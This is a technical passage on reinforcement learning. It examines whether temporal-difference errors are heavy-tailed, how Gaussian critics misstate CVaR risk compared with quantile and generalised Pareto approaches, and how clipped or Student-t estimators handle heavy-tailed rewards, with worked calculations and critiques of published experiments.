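Suppose the TD errors in every state are Gaussian with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 in 90% of states and 5 in the other 10%, and the agent visits all states equally often. The variance of the pooled errors is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so the pool's fourth moment is 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 625) = 190.2. The excess kurtosis is

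190.2/3.4² − 3 ≈ 13.5

although it is zero in every state. More generally, if V is the variance in a randomly chosen state, a pool of zero-mean Gaussians has an excess kurtosis of 3·Var(V)/E[V]². Any difference in variance between states makes it positive.

The other checks are misleading too. Errors at least five standard deviations above the mean occur about once in 300 draws from this pool, more often than under the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The mean excess rises from 1.1 at a threshold of 0 to 3.0 at a threshold of 3, as it would for a power law. It then falls to 1.9 at a threshold of 10, but a sample of 1,000 errors contains only about two above 10. The Hill estimate is about 1.6 from the top 5% of a large sample, which would mean infinite variance, but 3.4 from the top 1%. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of its own state removes all these signs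 of heavy tails.

If Gaussian errors are pooled over a finite number of states, the tail of the pooled errors eventually becomes Gaussian. If the variance differs continuously across states, the tail may never become Gaussian. For example, when the variances follow an inverse-gamma distribution, the pooled errors follow a Student-t distribution exactly and have a power-law tail, even though the errors in each state are Gaussian.

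Pooling errors across actions can also hide a dangerous action. If the agent takes the risky action once in 1,000 steps, and 1 in 100 of those actions causes a crash, then a crash happens once in 100,000 steps on average. A pool of 10,000 errors then has a 90% chance of containing no crash.

### What studies have measured

In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) found skewed errors that a Gumbel distribution fitted better than a Gaussian. The Gumbel distribution is the typical shape of the largest of many random values. It has one long tail that falls exponentially and one very short tail. They trained two standard actor-critic algorithms, SAC and TD3, on simulated robots for 100,000 steps and logged errors every 5,000 steps. With SAC, the Gumbel curve fitted well on the Cheetah and Walker tasks but less well on Hopper. They clipped the errors to the plotted range before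 fitting so that large outliers would not dominate the fit. Clipping is reasonable for comparing the main body of two curves, but it discards the evidence about extremes.

Lv and Zhou (2023), in *LLQL*, compared three shapes on eight tasks with live interaction (online) and nine with a fixed dataset (offline). The logistic distribution, a symmetric bell with exponential tails and an excess kurtosis of 1.2, fitted best on all 17. Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. A selection of their results:

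| Task | Logistic | Gumbel | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, online | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| Inverted double pendulum, online | 0.021 | 0.079 | 0.023 |
| Humanoid standing up, online | 0.269 | 0.322 | 0.291 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality dataset | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.069 |

The margins are often small, and on the humanoid task none of the curves fits. By this measure the Gaussian fit better than the Gumbel on 13 of the 17 tasks, contrary to the pattern Garg and colleagues reported. Even the best-fitting curve can fit poorly. With 10,000 independent errors, a test at the 5% level would reject any curve with a statistic above 0.014, and the lowest value for the logistic was 0.021. The statistic is also insensitive to rare events, because adding a crash with probability 1% changes the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01.

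*Symmetric Q-learning* (Omura, Osa and colleagues, 2024) examined value errors on five simulated-robot tasks and found that skewness varied by task and over time. The errors had a longer left tail on Humanoid and HalfCheetah at the steps shown, and at some steps they were already roughly symmetric. On Walker2d, the shape differed between 130,000, 235,000 and 265,000 steps. The comparisons are visual, and the main figure shows steps chosen because the errors were distorted, so we can't tell from it how common strong skew is.

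Kim and colleagues, in the July 2026 version of their paper, compared value errors at the start and end of training. Pooled errors from SAC and from PPO, an algorithm whose critic predicts the value of states instead of actions, looked heavier-tailed than a Gaussian, and more so at the final evaluation. Errors from the value-based algorithm DQN also departed from a Gaussian. PPO's errors still did so after the researchers removed the noise they had added to the environments. Their evidence is a set of histograms with fitted curves. They give no table of kurtosis values and don't report the number of training runs.

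Their critics also learn a shape parameter β, whose average stayed below the Gaussian value of 2. This adds little evidence about the tails, because the released code fixes the scale at 1 and replaces |δ|^β in the likelihood with β|δ|. Apart from the weighting across critics, the β that minimises the resulting loss depends only on the average absolute error. It falls below 2 whenever that average exceeds about 0.009, even if the errors are exactly Gaussian.

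### The argument for Gumbel errors

Garg and colleagues explain their result with extreme value theory. Under suitable conditions, the maximum of many independent values with roughly exponential or lighter tails approaches a Gumbel distribution after rescaling. The maximum of independent Gumbel variables with the same scale also has a Gumbel distribution.

They imagine many independently trained critics, each of which predicts the correct target plus a random error ε with mean zero. In Q-learning, the next target uses the highest predicted value among the available actions:

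r + γ max over a′ of [Q̄(s′, a′) + ε(s′, a′)]

Here Q̄ is the average prediction across the critics. Taking the maximum tends to select actions whose errors happen to be high. New critics then learn from these targets, and the next update takes another maximum. Garg and colleagues argue that after many rounds the errors become Gumbel-distributed and stay that way. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) restates this model, with independent Gumbel noise for every action.

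Independence is the weakest premise, because one network predicts the values of all actions and its errors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the error for each of ten actions is a shared Gaussian part with standard deviation 1 plus an independent part with standard deviation 0.1. If all ten actions are equally good, taking the maximum leaves the shared part unchanged and adds the largest independent part, which has a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the error in the maximum is almost exactly Gaussian. Garg and colleagues say that shared parameters and correlated errors may weaken the effect.

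Even when the errors are independent, their maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution only if several actions have similar values. If one action is clearly best, its error passes into the target unchanged. With two equally good actions and independent Gaussian errors, the maximum has a skewness of 0.14, compared with 1.14 for a Gumbel. If the errors have power-law tails, their maximum also has a power-law tail, so it doesn't approach a Gumbel.

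Repeated maximisation also does less to make errors Gumbel than the argument suggests. Garg and colleagues show that each update multiplies the scale of the Gumbel noise by γ when transitions are deterministic and new critics add no error. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the original scale remains after 500 updates. In practice, each round of fitting adds new error, and the argument gives no reason to expect that error to be Gumbel. When transitions are random, updates also involve averaging, which does not preserve the Gumbel shape. Garg and colleagues expect a mixture of Gumbel and Gaussian errors in that case but do not specify its form.

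The algorithms they measured don't compute an explicit maximum over actions. SAC and TD3 instead use an action from the actor, which has learned to choose highly valued actions. Both also normally train on the lower of two critics' predictions, which counteracts the effect of a maximum. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (Omura, Osa and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the reasons to expect an error distribution between Gaussian and Gumbel. The PPO result raises another doubt, since PPO's critic learns without any maximum over actions and its errors still had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

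Lv and Zhou extend the same argument to derive the logistic shape. They treat the target and the prediction as independent Gumbel variables of nearly equal scale, whose difference is approximately logistic. Their proof assumes a finite set of actions, deterministic transitions, independent starting values and γ close to 1. They illustrate it with a table of 5 states and 5,000 actions filled with independent Gaussian values, which avoids the correlations that a neural network introduces. *Double Gumbel Q-Learning*, by Hui, Courville and Bacon, also derives two Gumbel noise sources but lets their scale vary by state. Pooling errors from states with different scales would give an excess kurtosis above the logistic value of 1.2.

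### Why the findings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the error. Garg and colleagues used one current critic and the actor's average action, and they left out the bonus that SAC adds for random behaviour. Omura and colleagues included that bonus and computed targets from the lower of two slowly updated copies of the critics. Sign conventions also matter. Omura and colleagues treat left skew as evidence against the Gumbel assumption, but under the likelihood used by Garg and colleagues, the target minus the prediction has a long left tail, so left skew alone does not contradict the assumption.

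The choice of candidate curves also limits what each study can find. Garg and colleagues compared a skewed curve with a Gaussian, so they could not detect a symmetric shape with heavier tails. Kim and colleagues fitted a symmetric family, which cannot represent skew, and they note that a comparison with the Student-t is missing. Lv and Zhou's three candidates all have exponential or lighter tails. These comparisons show that pooled TD errors often differ from a Gaussian, but they don't establish a power-law tail.

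Pooling errors across states, actions and stages of training probably explains much of the rest. The simulated robots in the tests by Garg and colleagues move deterministically, and the actor's average action is fixed for each state, so each state-action pair has only one TD error while the critic is frozen. The spread in the histograms must therefore come from differences between the pooled states, actions and stages of training, and those differences depend on the task.

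Pooling could also explain why the tails grow during training. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 in every state, and training reduces it to 1 in 90% of them. The pool's excess kurtosis then rises from 0 to 13.5, although the errors have not grown in any state. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that exploration produces occasional large errors. Grouping the errors by state could distinguish these explanations, which pooled histograms cannot do. Lv and Zhou also describe kurtosis as rising during training. A single logistic distribution cannot explain this rise because its kurtosis is the same at every scale.

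### What heavy-tailed TD errors imply about risk

A heavy-tailed histogram of pooled TD errors shows that a few transitions differ from the critic's predictions by far more than the rest. It does not identify a dangerous action, because the critic may still be learning, as in the corridor whose return is always 10. The large errors may also be positive, meaning the result was better than predicted.

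An action can be unsafe even if the histogram of its TD errors has no extreme values. For example, a loss of 500 that builds up over 100 steps can appear as 100 TD errors of −5, none of which stands out. How one-step errors combine into a return depends on discounting and on whether bad steps tend to occur together.

The evidence is stronger if rare, very negative TD errors still appear when the designer freezes the critic and policy and repeats one action in one state. The reward or the value of the next state must then vary by chance. To check how much this variation affects the returns, the designer can reset the simulator to that state 1,000 times, take the action each time and record the complete returns. The risky action would lead to about ten crashes. If the returns instead cluster tightly around a value far from the critic's prediction, the problem is estimation error, and the designer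 should correct the critic before using it to judge risk.

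## How far a Gaussian critic misstates the risk of an action

The simplest risk-sensitive critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of each action's return and treats the return as Gaussian. Even if both predictions are exactly right, the CVaR calculated from them can be several times too low, or it can be too high. The error depends on the tail mass p and on the shape of the distribution, which the mean and standard deviation do not describe.

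### Calculating CVaR from two numbers

Write the loss as X = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable with density φ, and let z be the value that Z exceeds with probability p. CVaR is the average of X over the cases in which Z is above z. The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral of xφ(x) from z to infinity is φ(z). Dividing by p gives the average of Z in the tail, and therefore

CVaR = μ + σ·φ(z)/p

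The multiplier φ(z)/p is 0.80 at p = 50%, 1.75 at 10%, 2.67 at 1% and 3.37 at 0.1%. With a Gaussian critic, the choice of p only determines how many standard deviations to add to the mean.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) uses this calculation in an actor-critic method for simulated driving. The method works with returns, so it subtracts the standard deviations instead of adding them. It needs a CVaR for every state-action pair at every update, and Tang and colleagues thought estimating it by sampling would take too much computation. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to safety limits. Its algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost below a threshold.

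The WCSAC paper gives the multiplier correctly, but *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* prints φ(p)/Φ(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function. At p = 2%, this gives 0.79 rather than the correct 2.42. If the experiments used the printed formula, the agents were much less risk-averse than their settings suggest, since 0.79 is about the right multiplier for p = 50%.

Both critics learn the standard deviation from a recursion similar to the one for the mean:

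Var(G) = Var(r + γQπ(s′, a′)) + γ²·E[Var(G′)]

Here G′ is the return from the next step onwards. The first term is the variance of the one-step target, and the second is the variance that remains after that step. The recursion holds for any return with finite variance, so a critic can in principle learn the mean and variance correctly even when the return is far from Gaussian. The error comes from converting them into a CVaR.

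### The size of the error

The table compares a Gaussian loss to a Student-t loss with 3 degrees of freedom. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a Gaussian critic would assign the Gaussian values to both.

| Tail mass p | VaR, Gaussian | VaR, Student-t | CVaR, Gaussian | CVaR, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.36 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 4.04 |
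| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.90 | 3.37 | 8.90 |

At p = 10%, the Gaussian slightly overstates the CVaR of the Student-t loss. Extreme values account for much of the Student-t's variance, so its ordinary values must lie closer to the mean. The two CVaRs are equal at about p = 8%. At 1%, the true CVaR is 1.5 times the Gaussian one, and at 0.1% it is 2.6 times.

At p = 5%, the Gaussian overstates VaR but understates CVaR. This can mislead a designer who tests the critic by counting how often losses exceed its predicted 5% VaR. Losses would exceed it only about 3.3% of the time, so the critic would appear to overstate risk even though its CVaR was too low.

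The gap keeps growing as p shrinks. The closed formulas in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) imply that, for a Pareto loss with tail index a above 1, CVaR is a/(a − 1) times VaR at every p. With an index of 3, CVaR is always 50% larger than VaR. Under a Gaussian it is 15% larger at p = 1% and 9% larger at 0.1%, and the percentage keeps falling toward zero as p shrinks. Making p a thousand times smaller multiplies CVaR by about ten for a power-law tail of index 3, whereas Gaussian CVaR grows only like the square root of the logarithm of 1/p. A larger fixed multiplier can therefore correct the Gaussian formula at one value of p but not at every value.

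There is a limit to how far a correct mean and standard deviation can mislead. Let I equal 1 for the worst fraction p of outcomes and 0 otherwise. Then p times the difference between CVaR and the mean is the covariance of X and I. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of I is √(p(1 − p)), so

CVaR ≤ μ + σ·√((1 − p)/p)

At p = 10% the largest possible multiplier is 3, compared with 1.75 for a Gaussian. At 1% it is 9.9 instead of 2.67, and at 0.1% it is 31.6 instead of 3.37.

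The risky action with the 1% crash reaches this limit at p = 1%. Its loss has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 49.7. The true CVaR at p = 1% is 490, the loss in a crash, but the Gaussian formula gives 128. At p = 10%, the true CVaR is 40 and the Gaussian formula gives 82. So even when the critic predicts the mean and standard deviation correctly, the formula understates the CVaR by a factor of almost four at p = 1% and overstates it by a factor of about two at p = 10%.

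### When the critic prefers the more dangerous action

An agent that only compares actions is unaffected by errors in CVaR as long as they don't change how the actions rank. Suppose action C has a Gaussian loss with standard deviation 1.2, and action D has a Student-t loss with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to standard deviation 1. Both losses have mean 0.

| CVaR at p = 1% | Action C | Action D |
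|---|---|---|
| Gaussian critic | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| True value | 3.20 | 4.04 |

The critic ranks D above C, although D's worst outcomes are on average about a quarter worse than C's. More training data would not correct this ranking, because the critic's mean and standard deviation are already correct.

When two actions have equal means, a Gaussian critic rates the one with the smaller standard deviation as safer at every p, but the correct choice depends on p. At p = 10%, D is safer, with a CVaR of 1.68 against 2.11 for C. At 1%, C is safer unless its standard deviation exceeds 1.52, and at 0.1% that limit rises to 2.64. For p = 1% and 0.1%, the critic ranks the actions wrongly when C's standard deviation is between 1 and the corresponding limit.

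A Gaussian critic can make an even worse mistake when the rare outcome is good. An action that loses 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and wins 490 in the other has a mean loss of 5 and a standard deviation of 49.7, the same as the risky action's. Its true CVaR at p = 1% is 10, because it never loses more than that. The Gaussian formula gives 138, so the critic ranks it as more dangerous than the risky action, which it scores at 128.

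### How one-step errors add up to a return

The studies of TD errors in the previous section don't directly show how wrong a Gaussian critic is, because CVaR depends on the whole return. The link is the identity from the drive-home example: with a fixed critic, the total error is the discounted sum of the TD errors. To derive it, let Q_t be the critic's prediction at step t, and multiply each TD error by its discount:

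γ^t·δ_t = γ^t·r_t + γ^(t+1)·Q_(t+1) − γ^t·Q_t

When these terms are added over an episode, the rewards sum to the return G. Each later prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and only the first remains:

G − Q₀ = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

The prediction has to be zero at the end of the episode. In an episode that never ends, it is enough that the discounted prediction shrinks to zero.

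With a perfect critic, each TD error has mean zero given everything that happened before it. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of the return is the sum of their variances, with the variance at step t weighted by γ^(2t). If every TD error has variance v, the total is v/(1 − γ²), or about 50v at γ = 0.99.

If the errors are also independent and have the same finite excess kurtosis, their sum is much closer to a Gaussian. The relevant quantity is the fourth cumulant, which is the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance. It adds up across independent variables, and discounting a variable by γ^t multiplies it by γ^(4t). The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ⁴), and dividing by the squared variance of the return gives

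excess kurtosis of the return = (1 − γ²)/(1 + γ²) × excess kurtosis of one TD error

The excess kurtosis of the returns is that of the TD errors multiplied by 0.105 at γ = 0.9, 0.010 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, TD errors with a Laplace distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 3, would produce returns with an excess kurtosis of 0.03.

The return can remain far from Gaussian even after a hundredfold reduction in excess kurtosis. If every step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash and is otherwise uneventful, one step has an excess kurtosis of about 10,000, and the return still has one of about 100. That is close to the value for the risky action with the 1% crash, because a discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next hundred steps, over which the chance of a crash is about 1%.

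In *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2023) prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions, if rewards have a power-law tail with index a, the return has a power-law tail with the same index. This holds even if only one reachable state has such rewards, as long as no other reachable rewards have heavier tails.

The reason is that a very large return almost always comes from one very large reward. If one reward exceeds x with probability of about c·x^(−a), then the reward at step t, after discounting, exceeds x with probability of about c·γ^(at)·x^(−a). Adding these probabilities over all steps gives

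P(G > x) ≈ c·x^(−a)/(1 − γ^a)

Discounting changes the constant in the return's tail probability but not the exponent. If rewards are independent and follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and γ = 0.99, the return exceeds its mean by more than ten standard deviations about once in 50,000 cases. That is about ten times rarer than for a single reward, but still far more common than under a Gaussian.

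Such a return looks Gaussian out to about three standard deviations. A Gaussian critic could therefore be adequate for it at p = 1% and fail at p = 0.01%, where the true CVaR is about 9 standard deviations above the mean but the Gaussian formula gives 4.0. The kurtosis formula cannot predict this failure because the return's fourth moment is infinite.

Dependence between steps can also keep the return from becoming Gaussian. For example, a market might be calm in 90% of episodes and turbulent in the rest, with TD errors five times as large throughout a turbulent episode. If the agent cannot tell at the start which kind of episode it is in, the return is a mixture of two bell curves in the same proportions as the pooled errors in the previous section. Its excess kurtosis stays at about 13.5 however many steps the episode has, because adding steps makes each curve more Gaussian without changing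 their proportions or relative widths. At p = 1%, the return's true CVaR is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a Gaussian.

### Reasons to use a Gaussian anyway

The Gaussian formula takes little computation and applies to every p once the critic has learned a mean and a standard deviation. It also uses data efficiently when the return is Gaussian. With 1,000 independent Gaussian returns and a true standard deviation of 1, it estimates the CVaR at p = 1% with a standard error of about 0.07, compared with about 0.15 for the average of the ten worst returns. For the Student-t loss in the table, this extra precision matters little because the formula converges to a value that is 34% too low.

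*Normality-Guided Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2022) reports that returns are approximately normal for many policies and uses the normal shape to guide a critic that predicts quantiles. Its evidence includes plots in which the quantiles of trained critics lie close to a normal curve. These plots support using a Gaussian for the bulk of the distribution, but a crash with a 1% probability would barely show in them.

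Bounded rewards rule out the most extreme failures, since the return then has no true power-law tail. A Gaussian can even err on the side of caution by assigning probability to losses that cannot happen. One example in the 2021 WCSAC paper has two steps, and at each the agent incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.9. The total cost can never exceed 2, but the Gaussian CVaR at p = 10% is 2.5. (Yang and colleagues use the example to show the danger of limiting only the mean. With a limit of 1.95, the policy satisfies a constraint on the expected cost, yet its actual cost exceeds the limit 81% of the time.)

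A Gaussian critic is therefore most defensible when p is around 5 to 10% and the return is the sum of many small, weakly dependent effects, and least defensible when a single event, such as a collision, decides the outcome.

### Driving experiments with a Gaussian critic

In the driving tasks that Tang and colleagues used, returns fall into separate clusters because a collision gives a reward of −50, a completed manoeuvre gives between 10 and 60 depending on speed, and an unfinished one gives 0. The Gaussian critic still helped. In left turns across oncoming traffic that was faster or denser than in training, an agent set to p = 2% had no collisions, while an agent set to p = 100% collided in 15 to 26% of trials.

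A Gaussian critic can rank actions correctly even though its CVaR is badly wrong. Suppose a successful turn returns 30, a collision returns −50, and actions differ only in their probability of collision. As that probability rises towards one half, the mean return falls and the standard deviation grows, so the Gaussian formula always ranks the action with the lower collision probability higher. At a collision probability of 1%, the formula gives a CVaR (the average of the worst 1% of returns) of +8, but the true value is −50. The critic is therefore useful for choosing between these actions, but comparing its CVaR with a safety limit would be dangerous.

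In the harder highway merging tests, however, the p = 2% agent completed only 1 to 7% of the merges, although it collided in at most 1% of the tests. DDPG, which the method builds on and which maximises only the mean return, completed 95 to 99% and collided in 1 to 5%. DDPG also had no collisions under the left-turn training conditions, where the supposedly risk-neutral p = 100% agent had a collision rate of 15%. Comparing the method only with its own p = 100% setting therefore exaggerates the benefit of risk aversion. Tang and colleagues leave heavy-tailed and mixture distributions to future work.

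### Gaussian and quantile critics compared

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, tested WCSAC with a Gaussian safety critic and with one that learned quantiles of the cost, which lets it represent non-Gaussian distributions. Their first test was a game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each of 100 missions. Total costs were close to Gaussian, and both versions kept the CVaR at p = 10% below the limit.

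In a second version of the game, spies had to retire if their average reward was too low after five missions, which split the costs into a low and a high cluster. The Gaussian version met its constraint for p between 70% and 100% but became less safe as p fell, and it exceeded the limit at p = 10%. The quantile version met the constraint at every level tested. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the Gaussian's underestimate of the tail.

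That explanation is doubtful given the rules of the game. A spy who always chooses a risk level of 0.15 accumulates a cost of about 15, the limit, over a full career, and has a 2.4% chance of early retirement. Without discounting, the total cost has a mean of 14.7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The Gaussian formula then gives a CVaR of 18.6 at p = 10%, but the true value is about 15.8. Early retirement lowers the total cost but increases its standard deviation, so a Gaussian critic with the exact mean and standard deviation would have overestimated the risk and made this spy too cautious. At least part of the violation probably came from errors in the learned mean or standard deviation.

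One possible source of such errors is the loss function, which is the squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the square root of a variance target. If each target comes from a single transition, the critic learns the average of the targets' square roots, which is lower than the square root of their average. For the risky action with a correct mean, the variance targets are 75 and 240,075. Their square roots average 13.5, although the true standard deviation is 49.7. The predicted standard deviation can therefore be far too low even before anyone applies the Gaussian formula.

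Yang and colleagues also tested both critics on three simulated robot tasks, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1. They trained each version with ten random seeds and evaluated the final policies over 1,000 episodes. The table gives the quantity each version was meant to keep below the limit.

| Task and cost limit | Mean cost, Gaussian | Mean cost, quantile | CVaR at p = 50%, Gaussian | CVaR at p = 50%, quantile |
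|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv, 8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 40.4 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 22.6 |
| CarButton, 25 | 65.0 | 24.0 | 63.0 | 20.1 |

On the two harder tasks, the Gaussian version far exceeded the limit and the quantile version did not. But the shape of the tail cannot explain most of this difference. The gap is just as large in the first two columns, where the agents constrained only the mean and the constraint did not depend on the Gaussian assumption. In the agent trained to limit CVaR on PointGoal, the mean cost alone was 37.2, only 1.1 below the CVaR, so the agent's estimates were wrong for ordinary costs as well as rare ones. Yang and colleagues observed that the penalty for unsafe behaviour quickly settled at a low value in these runs, apparently because the critic already rated the policy as safe.

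With the CVaR constraint, the quantile version also earned less reward, averaging 9.2 on PointGoal and 0.6 on CarButton, compared with 19.5 and 7.1 for the Gaussian version. Part of that gap exists because meeting the limit requires giving up some reward. The experiment gives a practical reason to prefer the quantile critic on these tasks, but it doesn't measure the harm done by assuming a Gaussian tail.

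### Comparing fitted tails

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected total costs during training on several robot tasks. They fitted both a Gaussian and a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), a two-parameter family for how far outcomes exceed a high threshold. The GPD fitted better by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. They warn that the GPD can fit poorly when extreme costs are not much larger than normal ones.

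The result depends heavily on which data the Gaussian is fitted to. EVO uses the GPD to describe costs above the mean. Even if all costs were exactly Gaussian, the excesses above the mean would form only the right half of a bell curve. A new Gaussian matched to the mean and variance of those excesses would put 9% of its probability below zero, where there are no excesses, so its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be at least 0.09. A GPD matched in the same way would have a statistic of about 0.015. If both curves describe only the excesses, the GPD therefore fits better even when the original distribution has no heavy tail.

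A good fit to the generalized Pareto distribution does not imply a heavy tail, since the family includes bounded and exponential tails as well as power laws. The sign of the fitted shape parameter distinguishes them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is too insensitive to rare events to be reliable evidence about the worst 1% of cases.

Gao and colleagues also scored complete algorithms by dividing each one's average reward by its rate of constraint violations and normalising the result. EVO scored higher than the Gaussian version of WCSAC on all eight tasks, such as 0.267 against 0.163 on a car navigation task and 0.236 against 0.211 on a task where a simple robot drives in circles. WCSAC also scored lower than CPO, which constrains only the mean cost, on four of the eight. The algorithms differ in how they update the policy and reuse data as well as in how they model the tail, so it is unclear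 from these scores how much of WCSAC's disadvantage comes from its Gaussian critic.

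## Learning values from heavy-tailed errors

A critic learns a mean faster from heavy-tailed data if it gives extreme errors less weight, but an agent that must avoid disasters needs a critic that gives them full weight. For example, the risky action with the 1% crash has a mean return of 5, because its ordinary returns contribute 9.9 and its crashes contribute −4.9. A critic that treats the crashes as noise learns a value near 10 instead.

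### Skipping extreme updates

In the experiment where ordinary TD learning failed to converge, Cayci and Eryilmaz used 64 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a linear critic with four random features. Each reward was the state's mean reward plus Pareto noise of tail index 1.4, shifted to have mean zero. The critic took small steps, averaged its weights over time and capped the length of its weight vector at 30. Despite these common safeguards, single extreme rewards caused very large errors in a noticeable fraction of runs.

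The remedy, Robust TD learning, skips any update whose length exceeds a threshold b, which rises as training goes on. The paper calls this clipping, although the word usually means shortening a large update rather than discarding it.

To see why it has to rise, suppose the update g has a finite moment of order m, with m between 1 and 2, so that the average of |g|^m is at most some number u. Every skipped update has |g| above b, so |g| is at most |g|^m/b^(m−1). Every update that remains has |g| of at most b, so g² is at most b^(2−m)·|g|^m. Averaging gives

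bias from skipping ≤ u/b^(m−1)

average square of the remaining updates ≤ u·b^(2−m)

A higher threshold reduces bias but adds noise. Cayci and Eryilmaz balance the two with a threshold of (ut)^(1/m) at step t. They prove that the expected squared error after T steps is at most a constant divided by T^((m−1)/m). With finite variance, m is 2 and the bound shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many steps. With a tail index of 1.4, m has to be below 1.4, and the same reduction takes at least 3,200 times as many steps. If no feature is redundant, a threshold of t gives a faster rate, and that multiple falls to about 320.

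A fixed threshold would leave a permanent bias. Suppose a single state gives Pareto-distributed rewards with index 1.4 and minimum 1, so the mean reward is 3.5. With the threshold b fixed at 100, the critic would skip only about one update in 660, yet it would learn a mean reward of 2.96. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would estimate the state's value as 29.6 instead of 35.

The guarantee is useful only over very long runs. With the settings of the 64-state experiment, the bound after T steps is at least 108,000/T^0.286. True values in that problem lie between −10 and 10, so a critic that always predicts zero has a squared error of at most 100, and the bound stays above 100 until about 40 billion steps. In practice, the method does much better than the bound. In further tests with 256 states, 128 features and an even heavier tail of index 1.2, ordinary TD learning often failed badly, while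 the robust version did well in every run shown.

The threshold formula also requires the designer to know u, a bound on a moment of unknown noise. Cayci and Eryilmaz's second guarantee holds with any chosen probability, but its threshold and step size depend on that probability too. Gradient descent outside reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) calls clipping one of the most widely used remedies when gradient noise has infinite variance, and notes that one leading guarantee needs thresholds tuned to the desired confidence and the starting point. *High Probability Convergence of Distributed Clipped Stochastic Gradient Descent with Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) also raises its threshold as a power of time. Its proof splits the error of a clipped gradient into a part that averages to zero and a bias from clipping.

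The early phase matters for an agent in danger. If a tabular critic learned the risky action's value with a threshold equal to the number of tries, it would skip every crash in roughly the first 500 tries, about five crashes on average. After that, it would count crashes, and its estimate would move towards 5.

Cayci and Eryilmaz also use the robust critic to train a policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed gap to the best policy takes 64 times as many samples when the variance is finite, and about 512 times as many at a tail index of 1.4. The best policy here is the one with the highest mean return, so the method makes learning robust but does not teach the agent to avoid risk.

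### Estimating the mean reward with a Student-t distribution

*Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk* (Bossaerts et al., 2020) reduces the influence of outliers by treating the two parts of the TD error separately. The reward r stays heavy-tailed throughout training, while γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) stabilizes as the critic learns. The method therefore stores all past rewards for each state-action pair, fits a distribution to them to estimate the mean reward, and applies ordinary TD updates only to the second part.

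For the mean reward, they fit a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom by maximum likelihood. The algorithm starts from the plain average m and variance s², and gives each reward R the weight

w = (ν + 1)s²/(νs² + (R − m)²)

It then recalculates m and s² with these weights and repeats until both converge. A reward's influence on m is its weight times its distance from m. This influence grows up to a distance of s√ν and then shrinks, so a reward a hundred units away moves m less than a reward a few units away.

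The test has two states and two actions. In each state, the better action gives an average reward of 2 and the other gives 1.5, with Student-t noise of 1.1 degrees of freedom. Each of the 100 runs lasts 200 episodes of 100 steps, and the agent explores only in the first ten episodes. The table shows how often the agent had the best policy at the end of every later episode.

| Method | Runs with the best policy throughout |
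|---|---|
| Ordinary TD learning | 1% |
| Separate reward estimate, plain average | 16% |
| Separate reward estimate, Student-t fit | 80% |

The increase from 16% to 80% is good evidence for the Student-t fit, because only the estimator changed. The increase from 1% to 16% is harder to interpret. The TD learner used a fixed step size of 0.1. With finite-variance noise, this makes its estimates vary as much as an average of 19 rewards. The other two methods used every reward in memory, so some of their advantage may come from averaging more data, which a shrinking step size would also achieve.

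Bossaerts and colleagues repeated the test with daily S&P 500 returns from 1970 to 2019, and the plain average did as well as the Student-t fit. This makes sense because the best-fitting Student-t had 3.29 degrees of freedom, so its variance is finite. In large samples, the Student-t fit needs about 57% as much data as the plain average to be equally accurate, but this hardly matters once the agent has thousands of rewards.

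The method works only if the errors are symmetric. The centre of a Student-t distribution is also its mean, so the fit can discount both tails without bias. The risky action's crashes are all on one side, so the fit discounts them and gives a value of 10. More data would not change this, whereas Robust TD learning eventually includes the crashes in its estimate. The test was also risk-neutral, because it measured whether the agent found the action with the higher mean.

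### How losses treat a large error

Most deep critics don't store their rewards, so they control outliers through the loss function. The derivative of the loss shows how strongly one error δ affects the prediction. For the squared loss δ²/2, the derivative is δ, which is unbounded.

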